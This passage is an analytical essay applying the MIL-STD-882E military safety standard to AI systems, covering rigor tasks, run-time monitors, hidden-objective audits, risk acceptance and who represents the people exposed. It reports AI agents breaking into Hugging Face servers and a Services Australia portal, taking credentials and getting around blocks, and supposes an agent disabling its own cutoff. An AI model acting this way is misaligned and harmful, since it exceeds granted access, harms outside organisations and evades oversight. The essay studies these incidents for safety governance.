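A simpler rule is to use the high end of the range. The Osprey's engineers seem to have done something like this in 2014, when their estimates for the gearbox fell on both sides of one in a million and the hazard was rated Serious. The rule is cautious, and it gives a team that wants a lower-ranking person to accept the risk a reason to collect better evidence. But almost any honest range for a severe AI hazard will reach 1 in 1,000, so nearly every such hazard would go to the directors or be forbidden, and the tiers would no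 longer be useful for sorting them.

Whichever estimate determines who must sign, the signer should see the full range of estimates and the assumption that affects it most. In the water system example, the form might state that the estimate depends on whether the model gives real help to people without engineering training. The signer could then ask for a trial to test this, or restrict access until the results are in, which is a better use of a senior person's authority than choosing between Remote and Probable.

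## Can required rigor replace a probability nobody can estimate?

MIL-STD-882E already has a rule for some hazards whose probability nobody can estimate, because ordinary software poses them too. The Department of Defense wrote that estimating the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" and that historical data cannot supply it. For software, the standard therefore relies on how bad the mishap would be and how much control the software has, which engineers can usually judge. Together, these factors set the level of rigor, meaning the amount of analysis and testing the program must do. If the program leaves any of that work undone, an official has to accept the gap as a risk.

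### Five categories of control

Suppose an air base uses an AI agent to move jet fuel between storage tanks. The hazard is that the agent could overfill a tank, and the mishap is a fire that kills workers, which has a severity of Catastrophic. The agent's software control category depends on what it is allowed to do and what else could stop an overflow.

| Control category | What the software does | The fuel agent in this category |
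|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to step in before a mishap | Opens and closes valves, with no separate cutoff |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to act; or displays a warning that an operator must act on at once | Opens and closes valves, but a float switch shuts the valve when the tank is full |
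| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent backups for each hazard | Proposes each transfer to an operator, with two separate cutoffs behind the operator |
| 4, Influential | Gives operators safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | Suggests a weekly transfer schedule |
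| 5, No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | Drafts invoices for the fuel |

The category describes one function in its surroundings, so the same model could fall in any of the five rows.

### From control to required work

Engineers then combine the control category with the severity category to get a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

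| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This table looks like the risk matrix but leaves out probability. An index of 1 means that engineers must examine the software as closely as the standard ever requires, not that the software is dangerous. Each index value has a minimum set of tasks and a default risk level that applies if the program doesn't specify or finish them.

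| Index | Required tasks | Risk level if unfinished | Who would have to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High | Component acquisition executive |
| 2 | Analyze requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious | Program executive officer level |
| 3 | Analyze requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium | Program manager |
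| 4 | Test safety | Low | Program manager |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers confirm the rating | None | Nobody |

### Who signs for the fuel agent

The fuel agent has no operator and no cutoff, so it is in control category 1. Because a fatal fire is Catastrophic, the agent's index is 1, and the program must do all five kinds of work.

If some of the required tasks have not been done, the program manager must document a choice between paying for them and preparing a formal request to accept a High risk. That request goes to the component acquisition executive and needs the user representative's concurrence. In the illustrative company scheme described earlier, a High risk would go to the independent directors.

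Under a probability rating, a team that believed the chance of a fatal overflow was 1 in 10 million would rate the risk Medium, and the program manager could accept it. Under the software rule, that belief doesn't lower the rating. Not knowing the probability counts against the program until it does the required work, which is the rule's best feature for anyone worried about optimistic estimates.

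Redesigning the depot can also change the required work. Adding a float switch moves the agent to category 2, but the index stays at 1 because the mishap is still Catastrophic. Adding operator approval and a second cutoff moves the agent to category 3 and the index to 2. The program then no longer has to analyze the code, and unfinished tasks are rated a Serious risk.

Completing the tasks does not eliminate the risk. Engineers use the results to judge how much the software contributes to the hazard, and an appendix gives example criteria based on how many independent barriers would remain after a software defect. The contribution is High if a defect could lead directly to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, Serious if one independent interlock or human action would remain, Medium if two would remain, and Low if three would remain.

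Counting barriers is easier than estimating a probability, but the count is meaningful only if the barriers don't fail together. Two float switches that share a power supply are closer to one barrier than two. The criteria can also rate the software's contribution to a fatal hazard as Low, although the main matrix never rates a fatal mishap below Medium.

### What the tasks find in a trained model

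The required tasks assume that people wrote down what the software should do, designed a way to do it, and turned the design into code that a reviewer can follow. Trained models don't meet this assumption. Developers choose the data, network structure and rewards that determine how a model learns, but what it learns is stored in a very large set of numbers that nobody wrote.

Code analysis shows the problem most clearly. Software with an index of 1 usually gets a demanding test called modified condition/decision coverage, which checks that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A conventional fuel controller might contain the rule "close the valve if the tank is 95% full or the pressure is too high." Three tests cover it: neither condition true, only the tank full, and only the pressure high. If the programmer had left out the pressure check, the third test would expose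 the mistake.

The code that runs a neural network is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, with few decisions of this kind. A handful of inputs could execute all of it and reveal almost nothing about when the agent would overfill a tank. Navy safety engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) reached a similar conclusion about the standard as a whole in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. They wrote that existing methods cannot analyze a trained system, that testing every input is almost impossible even for small systems, and that completing the full set of tasks for an AI function that could cause a Catastrophic mishap is therefore probably impossible.

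The other tasks fare somewhat better:

- Requirements are easy to write for the depot, where "never fill a tank above 95%" is a testable rule. They are harder for an agent with a broad job. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers developmental testing, says that requirements for autonomous behavior are often incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable.
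- Architecture and design analysis reveals little inside the network, but engineers can still analyze everything around it, such as which valves the agent can reach and what happens if it stops responding.
- In-depth testing still finds problems, but the results say little about conditions the testers didn't try.

How anyone can verify such components in safety-critical systems remains an open question, according to Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*.

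Read literally, the standard then leaves the program manager one option, which is to seek a High risk acceptance for every autonomous AI function that could kill someone, because no amount of money can buy an analysis that doesn't exist. That is honest, since the senior official would learn that nobody knows how the model will behave in every case. But a program that did every feasible task would get the same High rating as one that did none, so the rating would no longer give programs a reason to do the work. An executive who received the same form for every AI system would also soon sign it out of habit.

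### Taking control away from the model

Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend reducing what the model controls. Where a mishap would be Catastrophic, they regard category 3 as the safest achievable for software that controls dangerous hardware or supplies safety-critical information. In their fictional test case, two robots deliver hazardous packages, and handing one to the wrong person is a Catastrophic mishap. An ordinary navigation program guides each robot most of the way, and an image-recognition network takes over only near the recipient. Their questions for such a project include whether a technique without AI could do the job.

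A monitor can also limit the model while it runs. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, call this run time assurance. Simple software that engineers fully understand checks the output of a complex controller and overrides it when it is about to break a safety limit. Hobbs and Li consider this the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of neural networks.

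Their main example is the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, in which the complex controller is the pilot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It entered the fleet in 2014, and Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots. It uses no machine learning and followed more than three decades of research.

The system works because software can calculate when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. A float switch can similarly detect a full tank. But no simple measurement shows when a conversation about virology is helping a poisoner, so AI companies use other learned models as filters. Engineers can't fully analyze these filters either, so adding one does less to justify a milder control category than adding a float switch.

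Operator approval can also weaken over time. The fuel agent needs an operator to complete each transfer, but an operator who approves 200 correct proposals a day may stop reading them. The agent would then be much closer to category 2 in practice, though still classified as category 3.

### Guidance for learned software

The standard describes each set of tasks in one sentence. The details are in the Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), which dates back to 1999. According to conference slides hosted by NDIA, a defense industry association, the handbook doesn't collect these details in one place, and buyers and contractors struggle to turn them into requirements. The services' software safety authorities (JS-SSA) addressed this with a guide to the tasks, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018).

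In 2021 Nagy and Sivapragasam wrote that no guidance existed for analyzing the safety of AI functions. By October 2024 the Pentagon had a document called "Machine Learning and Level of Rigor System Safety Guidance" and was building a course around it, according to DeLuca and Vega's *Workforce Development* (2024). The course covers a separate criticality index for AI functions and the evidence that a program has completed its AI rigor tasks. The slides don't list those tasks, so it is unclear whether the tasks cover what a model has learned or only how its developers trained it.

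The Army's aviation and missile safety office is revising its own software rules, including the criteria for control, severity and rigor, to take account of AI. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, also lists AI among the topics for revision F of the standard. She recommends supplementing the usual hazard analyses with system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for control actions that would be unsafe in a particular situation. It considers four cases, which for the fuel agent would be:

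1. The agent doesn't close a valve when the tank is full.
2. It opens a valve to a tank that is already full.
3. It opens the right valves in the wrong order.
4. It keeps a valve open too long.

None of these requires a part to break or a programmer to make a mistake, and an engineer can list them without looking inside the model. The method therefore suits learned software better than searching for faulty code does. It produces constraints and test cases but no evidence that the agent will obey the constraints, and Mutuel doesn't consider it a complete solution.

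Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York went further in 2021 with AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Their running example is a self-driving car that has to detect pedestrians at a crossing. The method has six stages:

1. Define the component's role, its operating environment and the safety requirements it must meet.
2. Turn those into requirements for the model, such as how accurately it must locate a pedestrian and in what weather.
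3. Specify the data the model needs, and check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for the main choices.
5. Verify the model with data that its developers have not seen.
6. Install it in the car, test the whole system and monitor it in use.

Each AMLAS stage produces evidence and part of an argument that the component is safe. AMLAS fits learned models better than the standard's tasks because it examines the data, which shape much of a model's behavior. But the second stage usually sets a numerical performance target, and the fifth tests whether the model meets it. A NAVAIR briefing (2021) likewise says that expectations of an AI system should define a likelihood of success. Rigor therefore still involves a probability, but one that testers can measure, such as the share of pedestrians the model misses.

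AMLAS works for detecting pedestrians because developers can collect plenty of images, and it could work for a depot because thousands of fuel transfers could be simulated. But AMLAS was written mainly for models trained on labeled examples for a defined job, and its first stage is very hard to complete for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for whatever they like.

### How safety frameworks compare

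Frontier AI developers' safety frameworks also set requirements for a hazard without estimating its probability, but their triggers and consequences differ from those in the military rule.

| | MIL-STD-882E's software rule | OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the requirement | Severity and the software's control | The model's capability |
| What the developer owes | A minimum set of analyses and tests | Safeguards the company judges adequate |
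| If the work is missing | An official may accept the default risk level | No deployment at High, and at Critical no further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper because nobody may accept missing safeguards. But the company itself judges whether its safeguards are adequate, after seeing the test results and with a launch date in mind. A fixed list of tasks is harder to weaken because an outsider can check whether each task was done.

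Capability thresholds also help fill a gap in the military rule, which assumes that software has only the control its designers gave it. That is reasonable for a conventional fuel controller, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test. An agent skilled at hacking might disable the cutoff that put it in category 2, so its control category should reflect the access it could plausibly obtain as well as the access it has been granted.

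AI companies also sometimes treat uncertainty about a risk as a reason for caution. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. This resembles the military's default rating, except that Anthropic added protection instead of asking a senior person to accept the uncertainty.

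### Safety cases before training

A safety case requires engineers to argue that their work is enough to support a claim such as "the fuel agent will not overfill a tank", whereas a list of tasks only tells them what to do. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* proposes safety cases for Pentagon AI. Its overall claim covers only a system working within a defined scope, and it calls for weighing the risk that developers have misunderstood a hazard alongside the hazards they know about.

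OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require safety documentation before developers continue certain frontier training runs. It follows the same principle as the military's rule that risks must be accepted before exposure to them, since a model that uses tools during training can harm outsiders before anyone decides to release it.

Some claims about a training run suit this approach well. "The agents cannot reach the internet" is a claim about networks and access controls, which engineers can analyze and attack using established methods. "This training will not teach the model to deceive its monitors" is much harder to support because it concerns what the model will learn. A safety case at least puts both claims side by side, so a reader can see which has strong evidence.

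The detailed rules will need to specify who judges the case and what happens if part of it is missing. Under MIL-STD-882E, unfinished work receives a risk level and goes to an official.

### Effort is not evidence

One objection to both rigor tasks and safety cases is that a company can work hard, complete every form and still build something dangerous. The standard example is Britain's Nimrod surveillance aircraft, which had a safety case when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review for the British government found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the task as a paperwork exercise.

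There is also no accepted way to convert rigor into a probability. Nobody can show that software with an index of 1 fails one-tenth as often as software with an index of 2 once both have completed their required tasks. The Department of Defense claims only that the tasks increase confidence and may reduce the likelihood of a mishap. A list of completed reviews is therefore little help to an official who needs to weigh 5 expected deaths against a military benefit.

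The reply is that the tasks are designed to find specific flaws, so a clean result is evidence that a flaw is absent if the tasks would probably have found it. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that the fuel agent has a dangerous flaw, and that their tests never raise a false alarm. If the tasks find such flaws 75% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 2.7%. If they find such flaws only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers it only to 9.1%, even if the engineers worked equally hard. Reviewers know from long experience which methods catch which mistakes in conventional code, but the detection rate for learned models is mostly unknown.

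Researchers can measure how well an audit finds flaws by planting some. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams, who didn't know the goal, to investigate. Three teams found it. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data, did not.

Four teams and one planted goal are too few to establish a detection rate, and accidental flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. But the method would let a developer report, for example, that its required tasks found 30 of the 40 flaws planted by another team, instead of reporting only that it completed the tasks. The official asked to accept the fuel agent's risk would learn more from that result than from an estimate of how often the agent will start a fire.

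## Who speaks for the people exposed to the risk?

Under MIL-STD-882E, an official who wants to accept a Serious or High risk first needs the formal concurrence of the user representative. The Department of Defense defines that representative in two ways:

- When a system enters service, the representative is the command or agency that the Pentagon has formally designated, in its process for setting military requirements, to speak for the system's users.
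- For any other event, such as a test, it is the command or agency responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to the risk.

In both cases the representative must hold a rank equivalent to that of the accepting official.

### A command of equal rank

The rule on rank guards against deference. If the head of Army acquisition wants to accept a High risk of truck fires, someone of similar seniority has to respond on behalf of the drivers' command, because a major would find it hard to contradict an official so far above him. In a joint program every participating service must concur, according to Gill, so in principle any of the three services that fly the Osprey could block acceptance of a Serious risk. A command also has reason to read the rating carefully, because it loses people and equipment if the estimate is too low and isn't accountable for the program's cost and schedule.

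But the representative is a command, and the people in the truck are its subordinates. The command needs trucks for its missions, so it weighs the drivers' safety against having no trucks. Gill notes that once a system is in the field, a commander's ordinary decision to accept the risks of an operation in effect becomes the user's concurrence. The commander then speaks for the crew while also needing the mission done. The concurrence rule doesn't require anyone to ask the crew. Osprey crews flew for years without seeing the assessments that showed why they should land promptly.

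Civilians have less protection than the crew. The standard tells programs to consider hazards to the public, and a fire that kills a shopkeeper beside the road is as Catastrophic as one that kills the driver. But the shopkeeper belongs to no command, so no user representative concurs on his behalf. For Medium and Low risks, the user representative takes part in the process but doesn't have to formally agree, so even the driver has no one who can refuse to accept a fatal hazard that the team rates Improbable.

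### A named official instead of a public norm

This gap follows from how the standard defines acceptable risk. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) observe that MIL-STD-882E lets an identified authority decide what risk is acceptable and does not refer to the norms of industry or society. They attribute this to combat, where a force may urgently need a capability that still carries unmitigated risk. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, instead defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts".

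The car standard gives outsiders a norm to appeal to but doesn't specify who applies it. In practice, the manufacturer judges first, and a regulator or court may disagree later. The military standard specifies who decides but gives outsiders no grounds for objecting.

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, also show why a lower death toll isn't enough to make a risk acceptable. They imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. Suppose annual deaths fell from 800 to 100 among vehicle occupants and rose from 200 to 400 among pedestrians. A pedestrian could reasonably object, because people in cars would get all of the benefit while people on foot would face more danger.

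Koopman and Widen give a real example from San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Eleven were near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that this is partly because emergency crews go there so often, but the people waiting for those crews had not chosen to take a robotaxi. They would define a system as acceptable only if it meets a set of constraints, including limits on who bears the risk. To meet those limits, a developer has to identify the people who could be harmed. A robotaxi company can do this fairly easily, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model may not learn who they are until something has gone wrong.

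### Two intrusions into outsiders' systems

Hugging Face had no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents into its systems in July 2026. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained working credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that they got into accounts at four more public services using credentials that other people had left exposed online. Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* say OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained.

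An earlier intrusion came to light through OpenAI's later review of its own records. An internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of a public model, had been researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and messages tabled in parliament:

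- On June 19, Australian time, the agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally.
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later.
- On September 15, the agency confirmed that the vulnerability was real.
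- It took nine days from the email for the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute to hear of it.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more troubled that the agent had found a way around the portal's blocks. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also complained about the delay in telling the government, which heard 83 days after the intrusion and 29 days after OpenAI had a record of it.

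The military rule would have protected neither organization, even if OpenAI had followed it exactly. For a test, the representative is whoever is responsible for the equipment at risk, so here it would have been Hugging Face. But the rule covers known hazards, and a developer that believes its test environment is sealed has no reason to ask anyone outside it. In the Medicare case the obstacle is the severity scale, which has no entry for breaking into a system whose owner had refused access. Judged by injuries and repair costs, that intrusion would probably rate Negligible. The risk level of a Negligible hazard can never exceed Medium, so nobody would have had to concur.

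A scheme for AI would therefore need someone to represent outsiders whom nobody can identify in advance, and to consult that person about more than deaths and financial losses.

### Risk without consent

A man who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger has done something wrong even if the gun doesn't fire. He risked the stranger's life for his own purposes, and the stranger had no chance to refuse. On this view, the wrong lies in imposing the risk, so a clean safety record doesn't excuse it. A risk acceptance signed by someone inside the organization that benefits doesn't excuse it either, because one person can't consent for another.

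Strictly requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would forbid almost everything. Every driver puts pedestrians at risk, and every airliner endangers the people under its flight path. An activity that put the whole world at risk would need the consent of eight billion people. If each of them independently had a one in a billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 0.03%. Refusal can also endanger people, because one objector could block a vaccine as well as a weapon.

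The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a middle position in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argued that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving more or less meets this condition, because pedestrians are often drivers or passengers too, the same rules bind everyone, and insurance pays many of the victims.

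AI development meets these conditions only in part. Many people who could be harmed by a model also use one, and they may gain from better medicine or cheaper services. But the exchange is unequal, because a hospital patient in Brisbane imposes no comparable risk on an AI company. The company writes most of the rules. Compensation is possible for a wiped database, hard after a mass poisoning and impossible after extinction. People can't judge whether a system works to their advantage if they don't know what it has done, so the 83 days of silence were a more serious failing than the stolen file names.

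Defenders of the developers can answer that nobody asked the public before releasing web browsers or search engines, and that most people would accept the bargain if someone explained it to them. That may be true of everyday uses, but it is a guess about what other people would say, and the company making the guess profits if it is right. The guess also gets weaker as the risk grows, since people who put up with a chatbot's mistakes may not accept a small chance of an engineered epidemic.

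### Who should set the limit?

If individual consent is impossible, some collective decision has to replace it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies have taken over that decision and have no right to it. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the analysis of technological risk. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should estimate a risk but not decide how much of it society will tolerate. He saw experts taking over that decision as a sign of an autocratic society.

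For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper bound of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, roughly the risk people accept in routine living, and a design target of 1 in 100 million. Across the world's population, those rates equal 800,000 and 80 deaths a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert implied that advanced AI could add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year from epidemics, or about 1.5 per 10 million people, which is far below Starr's upper bound but 15 times his target.

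Those deaths would also come all at once, in an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. Risk analysts distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. An AI model could meet a limit on individual risk but exceed a limit on societal risk. An engineer can calculate both risks, but no calculation can settle which one should determine whether the company may release the model.

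Khlaaf and Myers West want bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and courts to set the limits. They concede that this work can take years or decades. Until it is done, each company's own limit applies by default.

Their trust in military standards is also hard to reconcile with their argument. They want policymakers to preserve those standards, yet the matrix in MIL-STD-882E was set without public deliberation, and the standard puts no ceiling on the risk that can be accepted.

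Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss existential risk from AI as speculative, but a reader who disagrees has more reason to accept their main point. If a model could endanger everyone, everyone has a stake in how much risk is accepted, and a company's customers and shareholders are a tiny fraction of those people.

### Candidates for the seat

In AI governance, an equivalent of the user representative would need the power to refuse a risk, enough information to judge it, and a real connection to the people exposed to it. None of the plausible candidates has all three.

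| Candidate | Power to refuse | Connection to the people at risk | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Over their own use | Speak for themselves | Rare |
| Company trust, such as Anthropic's | In a few cases | None, beyond its mission | Receives full risk reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Apparently none | None | Good |
| Citizens' assembly | Only if a legislature grants it | A random sample of one population | None |
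| Regulator | Where the law grants it | Answers to an elected government | Where the law requires it |

**Customers** are the closest match to a military user. A hospital that buys an AI agent knows its own wards, can demand evidence and can decline the product. For a hazard such as deleted records, requiring the hospital's signature would be an improvement. But the patients haven't agreed to anything, and the hospital saves money by using the agent. Customers also can't help with a model still in testing, and both 2026 intrusions came from agents OpenAI was running internally.

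Anthropic needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in marginal-risk cases, and no other outside body has as much formal power over those decisions. But the trustees don't answer to the people at risk. They can be conscientious on the public's behalf, as a chief executive can, but the reason for having a representative is to avoid relying on the conscience of decision-makers.

**Embedded evaluators** are outside specialists who work within a developer, ideally with an employee's access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by questioning the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument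 because it is one of OpenAI's assessors and hopes to do more of this work, but the July break-in supports its point about timing.

Some of these arrangements are much more independent than others. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, seems to fail the last condition. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic funds the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the nonprofit METR was getting employee-like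 access and would publish its results, which looks much closer to the letter's conditions.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors but writes that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Access also depends on who sets the scope of a review. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study only the July 7 to 13 events of the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On July 19, Axios reports, OpenAI's agents found a vulnerability in a machine beneath their test environment. They also broke into the company's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. The July 19 events fell outside the period the reviewers were asked to examine.

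Even an ideal evaluator only supplies evidence and doesn't consent to risk on the public's behalf. METR can report that a model's risk is higher than its developer claims, but nobody has authorized it to say whether the public should bear that risk. Evaluators are better suited to advising a representative of the public than to being one. One possible exception is Hugging Face, which is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. It could at least speak from experience as an organization affected by the risk, though only for organizations like itself.

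**A citizens' assembly** is the body most likely to resemble the people at risk. Organizers choose members at random, as for a jury, and members hear from experts over several months before making recommendations. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. An assembly could sensibly discuss how large a chance of a mass-casualty event is tolerable, and in return for what benefits. It could not review each new model, because it would be too slow and could not see confidential security details. Its conclusions also depend on which experts the organizers invite, and a legislature can ignore its recommendations. An assembly is therefore better suited to advising on a risk ceiling than to accepting the risk of a particular release.

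A regulator is the strongest candidate to represent the people exposed to High risks, because it can have the legal power to refuse a risk and some accountability to voters, and it can require the access that developers now give evaluators voluntarily. It still needs staff who can understand what they are shown. Services Australia took five days to confirm a flaw that OpenAI had already described to it, and its own systems had missed the intrusion in June.

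The problem is harder when the risk crosses borders. The people exposed to an American company's test may live in Australia. If the Pentagon's rule for joint programs applied to countries, every country whose people are at risk would have to concur. That would give nearly 200 governments a veto and bring back the problem of universal consent. Countries could instead let one regulator decide for a group of them, on agreed conditions such as prompt notice of any intrusion. Under such an agreement, Australia would still have had no vote on the June test, but it would have had a right to hear about the intrusion before September.

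## Can a hazard from an AI system ever be closed?

Developers can rarely remove an AI hazard. More often, they reduce the risk and someone accepts what remains. A military program may mark the hazard "closed" in either case.

### Following one hazard through the log

The Department of Defense requires every program to keep a hazard tracking system with eight kinds of data: the hazard, the mishaps it could cause, the risk assessments, the mitigation measures engineers identified, the measures they selected, the verification, the hazard's status, and every risk acceptance. The table shows how a program might fill them in for the supply truck whose fuel line runs close to the exhaust.

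| What happens | Data recorded |
|---|---|
| An engineer reviewing the drawings notices how close the line is | Hazard, associated mishap |
| The team puts the chance of a fatal fire at 2 in 1,000 per truck (High) and aims for 5 in 10,000 (Serious) | Initial and target risk |
| The prototypes have no heat shield yet, so the component acquisition executive accepts a High risk for road tests, after the user representative concurs | Event risk, first acceptance |
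| The team considers a new route for the line, a heat shield, a warning light and driver training, and chooses the shield | Measures identified, measures selected |
| Mechanics check that every truck has a shield, and testers measure the line's temperature on long climbs | Verification |
| An official at program executive officer level accepts the Serious risk for normal service, after the user representative concurs | New event risk, second acceptance, status |

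The hazard-tracking data that MIL-STD-882E requires don't include an owner or a deadline. An optional task adds the person responsible for action, the hardware or software version, the cause, the date of each acceptance and a history of changes. Even that list has no due date for the fix, so a program can comply with the standard without saying when it will finish a repair. In a 2012 briefing, *Hazard Tracking System Requirements and Options*, William Thacker of Booz Allen Hamilton suggested a longer list that includes an estimated completion date.

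### What "closed" can mean

The standard requires a status for each hazard, but none of its 49 definitions covers the word "closed". A program could use it for three different situations:

- Engineers have removed the hazard, for example by moving the fuel line to the other side of the truck. The matching probability level is Eliminated.
- Engineers have reduced the risk, and an official has accepted what remains.
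- Nobody plans to do more, and staff watch for signs that the hazard is getting worse.

The Osprey program office closes a hazard even when some risk remains. Under that rule, it would close the truck fire hazard, although the Army should still expect five fatal fires among 10,000 trucks. The office has closed 45 assessments, and its leaders say they eliminated 29 risks. If these are counts of the same kind of thing, at least 16 of the closed hazards could still cause an accident.

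According to Moldafsky, the office keeps general hazards such as bird strikes in "monitor" status even after accepting them, so that it can track trends and remind leaders and crews of the danger.

All three situations arise with AI systems too. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, list 24 hazards, such as mislabeled data, and ask developers either to document that each one is tolerable or to flag it as a shortcoming. They tried the method on a neural network that detects dangerous electrical faults in a power grid:

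- They ruled out discrimination against groups of people, because the network's only data are voltage and current.
- They would reduce errors from noisy measurements by retraining the network on distorted data, until its performance fell by no more than a set amount.
- They could not rule out that conditions on the grid would drift away from the training data, so they proposed regular checks for it.

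The trial consisted of four hours of interviews with the project's lead data scientist and a domain expert, so it shows how to sort hazards but not whether the network stayed safe. The network also does only one job, whereas developers of a general-purpose model can rule out far fewer hazards just by looking at the data.

### Where AI safeguards fall in the order of preference

The table below applies the standard's order of preference to AI safeguards. A program may move down a rank only when the higher-ranked options aren't feasible or don't reduce the risk enough.

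| Rank | Truck | AI model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the hazard by design | Route the fuel line away from the exhaust | Leave dangerous material out of the training data; give an agent no means of deleting files |
| 2. Alter the design to reduce the risk | Use a tougher fuel line | Make every deletion reversible |
| 3. Add engineered features | Heat shield | Filters that block dangerous answers; an isolated environment for tests |
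| 4. Add warning devices | Temperature light | Monitors that alert staff to suspicious use |
| 5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Driver training | Usage policies; written instructions to the model |

Refusal training, in which developers train a model to decline dangerous requests, is hard to rank. It changes the numbers that make up the model, so a developer could call it a design alteration, which is rank 2. But the dangerous knowledge remains, and safety depends on the model behaving as trained every time, much as the truck's safety would depend on a trained driver. The ranking matters because programs should avoid relying on the bottom rank alone against the worst mishaps. Rank 2 would be fair if trained refusals lasted as reliably as a tougher fuel line.

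Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training seems sturdier. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for several models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, far more than models with ordinary safeguards. They could still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, so filtering removed only part of the hazard.

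### Do corrected behaviors stay corrected?

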